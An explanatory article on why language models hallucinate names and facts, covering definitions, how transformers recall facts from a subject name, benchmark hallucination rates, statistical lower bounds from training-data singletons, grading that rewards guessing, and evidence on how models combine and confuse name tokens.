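# Why language models hallucinate names and facts, and where in the model the error begins

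## What a hallucination is and how a language model processes a name

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it learns many facts in the process. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", even GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, tends to continue with "Seattle". But the program produces a continuation even when its training didn't supply the fact, and a wrong continuation can read as smoothly as a right one.

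A hallucination is a specific false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. Many hallucinations involve proper names. Models have invented people, scientific papers, court cases and book titles, and they have made false claims about real people.

Researchers disagree about why language models hallucinate. The model may never have learned the fact. It may have learned the fact but represent the name too poorly to retrieve it. Or it may represent the name well but make an error later, when it retrieves the fact, selects an answer or has to distinguish between several names. Comparing these explanations requires a fixed definition of "hallucination" and some knowledge of how a model gets from the name it reads to the answer it writes.

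### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers used to apply the word "hallucination" to text that strayed from a document the model had been given, such as a summary with a claim that the original lacks. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the meaning widened as models became more capable, and many current works use the word for any fluent content that is factually wrong.

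Surveys now tend to label the two senses separately. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt. In their example of the first, a model asked who first travelled to Mars answers "Sarah Collins in 2022". In their example of the second, a model is given a passage about plastic pollution and ocean life and asked what harm the pollution does. It answers that the pollution disrupts recycling in cities, which may be true, but the passage does not support it. The two failures probably have different causes. With a document in the prompt, the model only has to find and copy the right words, so a mistake there reveals little about its memory. The disagreement about names and facts concerns factuality hallucinations, where the model must answer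 from information stored in its weights during training.

Two other kinds of wrong answer look like hallucinations from the outside. A model may accurately recall a falsehood from its training text, or a fact that is now outdated, such as the name of an office-holder who has left the post since training ended. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists flawed sources and outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, then concentrates on questions that ask a model for information it does not have. That separation makes sense for studying the mechanism, since copied and outdated errors involve no breakdown in recall. But the cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because an answer that names the wrong employer looks the same whether the model gave a former employer or invented one.

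A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example with "I don't know". The benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) classes both abstentions and wrong answers that admit uncertainty as errors rather than hallucinations, because the model doesn't present the content as fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should always reserve "hallucination" for confident mistakes. They reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

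Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the papers measure a single error rate without separating types of error. Results reported as predicting or reducing "hallucination" therefore often concern wrong answers of every sort, including copied errors, outdated facts and sometimes hesitant guesses.

### From a name to an answer

The standard account of how a model recalls a fact comes from three works. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced recall to the middle layers at the last token of a name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described how the answer gets from there to the end of the question. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain the first stage neuron by neuron.

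Nanda and colleagues gave the open model Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Before the model reads this text, software splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, but less common names break into several. In the experiments of Geva and colleagues, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea became "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

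The model, a design known as a transformer, replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector depends on little besides the token itself, so "Jordan" starts out much the same whether the text concerns the basketball player or the country. A stack of layers then adds to it. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, each layer computes

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

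where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its MLP sublayer. This running vector, to which every layer adds, is the residual stream.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "Jordan" can receive information from "Michael", but not the reverse. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of the MLP as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second outputs whatever training associated with that pattern.

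Attention only passes information forwards, so the last token of a name is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. Nanda and colleagues found that in Pythia, the first two attention layers bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The next few MLP sublayers use the pair to add facts about the person, after which a linear readout of the vector gives his sport. The model has to look up these facts from the combined name, because Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith share tokens but few facts. This step, in which early and middle layers add facts about a subject name to the vector at its last token, is called enrichment. Geva and colleagues observed it by translating such vectors back into vocabulary. At the last token of "Joe Montana", the vector from a late layer of GPT-J gave words including "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

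Meanwhile, the rest of the prompt, "plays the sport of", shapes the vector at the final position, where the model predicts the answer. Attention heads in later layers use this vector as a query to attend to "Jordan" and copy the requested fact to the final position, a step known as extraction.

Finally, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. "Basketball" takes one round, while a person's name usually takes several, and each new piece depends on the pieces already written. Because the probabilities always sum to one, this step produces a token even if extraction found nothing. "I don't know" is one of many possible sequences, and it is selected by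 the same process as the others.

### How good the evidence for this pathway is

Researchers gather the evidence by examining what happens inside models and intervening in it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as an athlete's sport, from a model's internal vectors. A high score shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Steering means adding a vector in a chosen direction to the model's internal vectors while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. The added vector can be large (Ferrando and colleagues used about twice the length of the residual vector), so a strong effect does not show that the direction matters as much in ordinary use.

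Activation patching means copying internal vectors from one run of a model into another to find which ones cause the output. If copying a single vector restores an answer that the second run had lost, the answer depends on information in that vector.

Meng and colleagues used a form of patching that they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on a factual prompt and recorded every vector. They ran it again with random noise on the name's tokens, which usually made the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded vector each time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the MLP contribution at that position, the gain peaked at 6.6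 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They then rewrote one MLP layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris, and on a standard editing test the method produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the layer stores the fact than the success rate suggests. As Geva and colleagues point out, Hase and others showed in 2023 that editing weights outside the places where such methods locate a fact can also change it.

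Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 questions each for GPT-2 and GPT-J and stopped the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. It fell by 35% to 45% when they blocked attention to the other words, but in earlier layers, so they think the query forms before the fact arrives. To measure enrichment, they counted how many of the top 50 words in a name's vector also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the person or thing named. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Switching off the early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 reduced it by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

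The results for extraction are less clear-cut. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 questions, at least one attention sublayer wrote the answer to the final position as its top word. In those cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when words were ranked by the name's vector, so the attention heads were selecting the answer rather than just copying the vector's top word. But in nearly a third of the correct answers, no attention sublayer did this, and MLP sublayers sometimes supplied the answer themselves.

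Later work has mostly upheld this outline, though the details vary with model design. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, for films, songs and cities as well as basketball players. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP sublayers in GPT-type models but finds that attention plays a larger role in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Recall is also less of a single chain than the first accounts suggested, since according to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), several separate mechanisms each push towards the answer and their contributions add up. Nanda and colleagues note that some extraction heads copy out an athlete's sport even when the question is about something else.

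Researchers still understand little about how the weights store facts. Nanda and colleagues gave up on a neuron-level explanation after months of work and came to suspect that the lookup has little structure to find. Two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still called the mechanisms of fact storage unclear in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*.

The larger gap for the study of hallucination is that this account covers only successful recall. Geva and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues, who studied an internal signal for whether a model recognises a name, observed that research on recall had concentrated on known facts and left hallucination aside. The experiments also used small models, versions of GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Gemma with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They did not test whether the same pathway runs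 in the largest current systems, or whether wrong answers depart from it at some definite point, though both are reasonable guesses.

### Subject names, answer names and the place of a fault

A subject name is a name in the prompt that the model must recall something about. An answer name is a name the model must produce. In "Beats Music is owned by", a prompt from Geva and colleagues, Beats Music is the subject name and Apple is the answer name.

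The experiments described so far focus on the subject name and examine the answer in less detail. Geva and colleagues, for example, treated the first token as the whole answer, so "Wash" could stand for "Washington". This method would miss an error in a name that begins correctly but goes wrong in a later token.

Yet the inventions that cause the most trouble are usually answer names. When a user asks for a paper or a precedent, the model must assemble authors and a title from pieces. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, from early 2026, reports results from a benchmark called HalluHard. On research questions, 38.6% of the references from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a check that the source existed when the model had no web search, compared with 7% when it did. A request for a paper or a precedent may contain no subject name, and then the early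 layers have no name to enrich.

When a prompt contains a subject name, a fault can be upstream or downstream of it. An upstream fault is already present in the vectors at the name's tokens. A downstream fault occurs later, even though those vectors hold enough information for the right answer. Suppose a model answers that Michael Jordan plays baseball. If the vector at "Jordan" already favours baseball, or contains no information about his sport, the fault is upstream. If it clearly contains basketball, the fault is downstream, and the model went wrong in extracting the sport or choosing a token.

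The word "enough" in that definition is hard to apply. A probe may detect a weak signal for basketball that no attention head in the model could use, so two researchers could reasonably classify the same mistake differently. If the model never learned a fact, the error counts as upstream, because nothing at the name's position could supply the fact. But the model could still have abstained, so an upstream fault explains why the right answer is missing but not why the model gave a false one.

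From here on, "upstream" means earlier in the computation that answers a question, not earlier in training. Some writers use the word for causes that come earlier in a model's development. Alansari and Luqman, for instance, trace the causes of hallucination through six stages, from data collection to the moment of use, and one could call bad data an upstream cause in that sense.

Load is how much a model must handle at once, whether competing names, text already written, or steps of inference. Unlike upstream and downstream, it describes a condition rather than a place. Heavy load could in principle corrupt the vectors at a name, or leave them intact and disrupt extraction.

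### How often current models give false answers

The most useful regularly updated figures for short factual questions come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions in six domains that a language-model agent wrote from academic and industry sources. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), separates accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, from the hallucination rate, the share of wrong guesses among the questions it does not get right. A hallucination rate of 90% therefore does not mean that 90% of the model's answers are false.

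The rates vary greatly between models. The rates for the first five models below come from *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis's own listings.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Version of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | earlier, June 2026 | arrowtsx.dev |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | earlier, June 2026 | arrowtsx.dev |
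| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | earlier, June 2026 | arrowtsx.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | earlier, June 2026 | arrowtsx.dev |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | earlier, June 2026 | arrowtsx.dev |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | earlier, April 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Command A+ | 14% | v1.1, autumn 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | v1.1, autumn 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | v1.1, autumn 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

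For two of these models, we can work out the shares of questions answered correctly, answered falsely, and declined or answered only in part. In April, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions answered correctly. If the rate of 86% refers to the same setting, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of the questions and declined or partly answered about 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a net score of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on a scale from -100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the rate of 11% implies that the model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% falsely, and declined or partly answered somewhat more than a third.

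The two models answered a similar share of questions correctly, on slightly different versions of the test, but GPT-5.5 gave about eight times as many false answers. Almost all of that difference comes from how often each model abstained. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still have large gaps in its knowledge, and a change in the rate does not by itself show that a model has become better or worse at representing names or retrieving facts.

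Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best of 40 models scored 13 and only four scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. An unknown part of the rise since then comes from the change of version.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to make errors. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 initial questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder reports that the best system in the first results, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, and in about 60% without web search.

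## The view that the fact was never learned

The simplest explanation for a false answer is that the model never learned the true one. Most people's birthdays appear in the training text at most once, perhaps in an obituary. A model that gives a date anyway will almost always get it wrong. The strongest argument for this view is the statistical one that a model that has learned to predict text well will make such errors at a rate that depends on its training data, whatever happens inside the network.

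### Why good prediction leads to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers a hypothetical model trained on $n$ documents, each of which states at most one fact. All the facts are true. The model then writes its own statements without a prompt.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could infer from what other people ate. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic facts such as 572 < 120523, because it can learn the rule behind them and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

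The proof also assumes that the model is roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in real text.

However large a model's training data is, some new text will state facts that are not in it. A calibrated model therefore has to give statements outside its training data about as much probability as the share of new text that states such facts. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false. For example, a person who ate one lunch on a given day could have eaten countless others, and a statement naming any of those would be false. As a result, nearly all of the probability given to unseen statements goes to false ones.

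A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, can use the training data as a sample to estimate how much new text will state facts missing from that data. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If a naturalist has recorded 100 butterflies, and 30 of them are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30%.

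Kalai and Vempala use this estimate to put a floor under the hallucination rate. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of training facts that appear once. The third term is negligible when there are far more false statements than true ones, and the last shrinks as the training data grow. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

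### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

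Their main idea is that a model can't reliably write true statements unless it can tell true statements from false ones. They set up a test that they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are plausible errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. For a model without prompts, they prove that

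$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The inequality holds because each way of misjudging a statement leads to errors in writing. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and will write it at least that often. If it rejects true statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of what it writes. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total share as real text does, so false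 statements have to make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

With prompts, the second term becomes $\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$, the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.5%.

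The size of $\delta$ depends on how the developers trained the model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns only to predict text. If it gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the imbalance. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. The inequality mainly concerns base models, which have been through pretraining only.

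The inequality applies to errors from any cause, not only missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds. The company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model, partly because models process tokens rather than letters. To conclude that the model never learned the fact, they need a further result about arbitrary facts.

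### The singleton rate

That result relies on the singleton rate, a version of Good's estimate for questions and answers. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, not counting "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Kalai and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. They then prove that, with at least 99% probability,

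$$\mathrm{err} \geq \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{E_{\min}} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $E_{\min}$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and $\delta$ is again the miscalibration.

Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them belong to people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. By Good's estimate, about one in five of the next birthdays to come up will belong to someone whose birthday the training text never gave. A base model that has learned to answer such questions with a date will be right about those people one time in 365, so its expected error rate is about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve about this error rate, so the estimate is a fairly tight lower bound.

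The model could memorise all 200 singletons and get them right, and they would still indicate how many other birthdays it has never seen. The rate counts statements rather than people. If the training text covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the singleton rate would be only 4.8%.

With 1,000 statements, the term that depends on sample size is about 2.4, which pushes the bound far below zero. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, and the 20% is only a rule of thumb. With a million statements and the same proportion of singletons, the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is about 8%, and with 100 million it is about 18%.

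Simulations support the rule of thumb. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared once and found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from near zero. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which fits the theory, since the bound weakens as miscalibration grows. They could count every fact in their controlled data, but it is much harder to count how often a commercial model's training text states each fact, in all its possible wordings.

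### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false answers. This post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about every birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average under that grading, and abstaining earns nothing. With a penalty of $L$ points for an error, the expected score for a guess at confidence $p$ is $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$.

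| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which a guess pays | Expected score of a guess at 20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric under which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They propose including the penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

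The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. *Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI post about the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but if each error subtracts a point, it scores −51 and the newer model −4. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point per error would put the newer model ahead.

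*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy for hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers to a question agreed, giving the first answer if they did and abstaining if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

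The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The remedy now beat the models' ordinary answers at all four penalties in the table above. For the penalty of zero, where abstaining never improves the score, they had changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers.

This experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful remedy look harmful. It is weaker evidence that such scores caused the hallucinations, because the researchers changed how they prompted and scored finished models, not their training. The results also suggest that bad incentives are only part of the problem. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, worse than if they had declined every question, even though the prompt stated the rule. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered many questions on which their chance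 of being right was too low.

Another possible fix is to penalise "I don't know" less during pretraining. Vempala told IBM Think, the company's online magazine, that this might make models worse overall, because researchers don't fully understand why the standard objective works so well. The same article quotes a podcast on the research in which Kate Soule, a director of product management for IBM's Granite models, said that current tests put accuracy first, but that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful either.

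### Frequency and accuracy

Earlier experiments had suggested that models learn common facts better than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. The researchers also retrained a model without some of these documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and likewise found that models did worse on questions about obscure subjects.

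These findings fit the view that the fact was never learned, but they extend it beyond the singleton argument, which concerns facts missing from the training text. In the frequency experiments, the models failed to answer even though many of the facts were present. The models may not have retained facts that appeared only a few times. Frequency might also affect how well a model retrieves a fact it did retain, and recent evidence suggests that large models encode many rare facts.

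Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer another explanation, in which more common facts override rare ones. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to name the other. In one illustration, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The link between relativity and Einstein is so common in training text that a model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not".

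They asked eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models 2,925 such questions. When the models had to choose from the names alone, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A model that can supply a fact when asked has learned it, so these errors need a different explanation.

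Hu and colleagues blame an imbalance in how often the training text mentions the two candidates and the facts associated with them. Their mathematical argument assumes that the prompt doesn't change which candidate the model favours, and they acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the two have often appeared together in training. The training text of these commercial models isn't public, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models misuse facts they have learned than that frequency is the reason. Still, it weakens the inference, which the older results seem to support, that models are less accurate on rare names because they failed to learn about them. A model may have learned about a rare name and followed a stronger association instead.

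### What the statistical argument leaves out

The theory works best for birthdays and much less well for invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala note that publications tend to appear many times in training text, because their authors list them, indexes copy them and other papers cite them. Few references appear only once, so the theory gives no reason for a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title alongside everything else. That would still mean the model hadn't learned the reference, but the bound doesn't predict or measure such failures.

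The assumption that facts are arbitrary also restricts the argument. In the 2023 version, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but real facts are often partly predictable. A model that has never read about a particular Icelandic footballer can reasonably infer that he speaks Icelandic, but not when he was born. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model could hallucinate less about people with predictable habits.

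In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the training data make some unseen statements plausible without showing whether they are true. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the model's probability on these plausible statements falls on true ones, the model makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for every hallucination among them. At $\gamma = 1/2$, it makes one discovery per hallucination. Under the conditions of the birthday example, where 20% of the model's output goes to unseen statements, about 10% of the output would then be false, rather than nearly 20%, if all the unseen statements it produced were plausible.

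To test the idea, models were trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training data had more facts that appeared only once made more proposals that were both new and correct. A high singleton rate thus suggests that a model will often go beyond its training data, but how many of the resulting statements are false depends on how predictable the subject is.

Calibration matters less than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They show that a model which gives probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone cannot eliminate the errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements. But they point out that, under the framework's definition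 of a fact, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but a user has no reason to mind. In podcast remarks quoted by IBM Think, Soule also said that "there are always going to be hallucinations". She may be right about general-purpose models, but the bounds don't prove it, because they apply to models that keep answering or stay close to the statistics of their training text. Current models of similar accuracy differ widely in how often they abstain, which suggests that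 post-training can move a model far from those conditions.

The argument also can't show where in the network the error begins. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The inequality holds for transformers and any other design that assigns probabilities to text, because it ignores how models are built. A model that never read someone's birthday, one that read the date but stored it badly, and one that stored it well but failed to extract it could all have the same error rate. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what the model does with the name.

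## The view that the name is poorly represented inside the model

On this view, the error has already occurred by the time the model finishes processing the subject's name. The vector at the name's last token should contain the facts the model has learned about that person or thing. If the vector lacks the relevant fact, or resembles the vector for someone or something else, the later layers cannot extract the right answer from it.

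A model could represent a name poorly in several ways. Its early layers may fail to combine the tokens of a rare or foreign name. It may confuse the name with a similar one. Or it may recognise the name as a unit but add few facts about it to the representation.

### Combining the pieces of a name

Tokenizers often split words at points that have nothing to do with their meaning. The tokenizer for Llama-2, an open model from Meta, splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and lowercase "hawaii" into four.

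In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs that Llama models turn such pieces into a single unit. They trained probes to identify nearby tokens from the vector at each position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the vector quickly lost information about that token and the one before it, which didn't happen at other positions. The researchers suspect that a representation of the whole name overwrites the pieces. But they used only questions that the models answered correctly, so they couldn't see what happens to a name that a model handles badly.

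Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, did find failures, though they tested words in general rather than names. They took the vector at the last token of a word that Llama-2 splits into several tokens, inserted it into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with the vectors from every layer. Some of those failures may come from the method, since the model was not trained to accept such vectors as input.

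*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how models combine tokens. Busigin and Pinter split words that a model normally reads as one token, then compared the vector for the pieces with the vector for the whole word. The results depended heavily on where the word was split. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2 predicted words such as "technology", much as it did after the whole word "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", which would make sense if the "d" began a new word. The model's top prediction was the same for the split word as for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of words whose vectors matched best, and 24% of the time among the fifth that matched worst.

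To see how pieces combine, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of words that share a piece. Llama-2 combines "po" and "or" into "poor" successfully, but combines "err" and "or" badly. For pairs like this, which share their last piece, copying the output of the second attention layer from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap between them on average. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

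They found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. Words split into more pieces didn't need many more layers. In Llama-2, which has 32 layers, two-piece words were mostly complete by the third layer and six-piece words by the seventh. So a large number of tokens may not be a serious obstacle in itself.

These experiments required words with a single-token version for comparison, which excludes most of the rare names that matter here. Busigin and Pinter say it is an open question whether the same mechanism handles those names.

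Some evidence also suggests that splitting a name into several tokens can help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports that models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies handled Arabic place names best, and that those with very large ones did worse. The proposed explanation is that a larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, so a place name that is also an ordinary word gets the same token in both uses. The tasks involved recognising names and finding answers in a passage, so the results are only weak evidence about recall from memory.

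### Confusing one name with another

Many names share tokens, and some are identical. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, distinguish the people and things that such names refer to. They collected the vectors for names in about 160,000 sentences and measured how well the vectors for each person or thing formed a separate cluster.

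In Llama-2, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state began mixed together but were clearly separate by layer 8. Across ambiguous names, the separation score (1 would be perfect) rose from 0.38 to 0.87 over the same layers.

The test gave the models more help than a typical question does. Sakata and colleagues entered each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, so the model had already read the words that follow the name. When the question "Where did Michael Jordan study machine learning?" is entered only once, the clue that this is the computer scientist comes after the name, so the vector at "Jordan" can't include it.

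Models had more trouble when one organisation had several dissimilar names. The Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia has also been called Taugrés, and its vectors scored only 0.5. Sakata and colleagues then asked Llama-2 when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using several names for each organisation. The model gave its most common answer 71% of the time for 20 organisations with similar names, but only 39% of the time for 20 with very different names.

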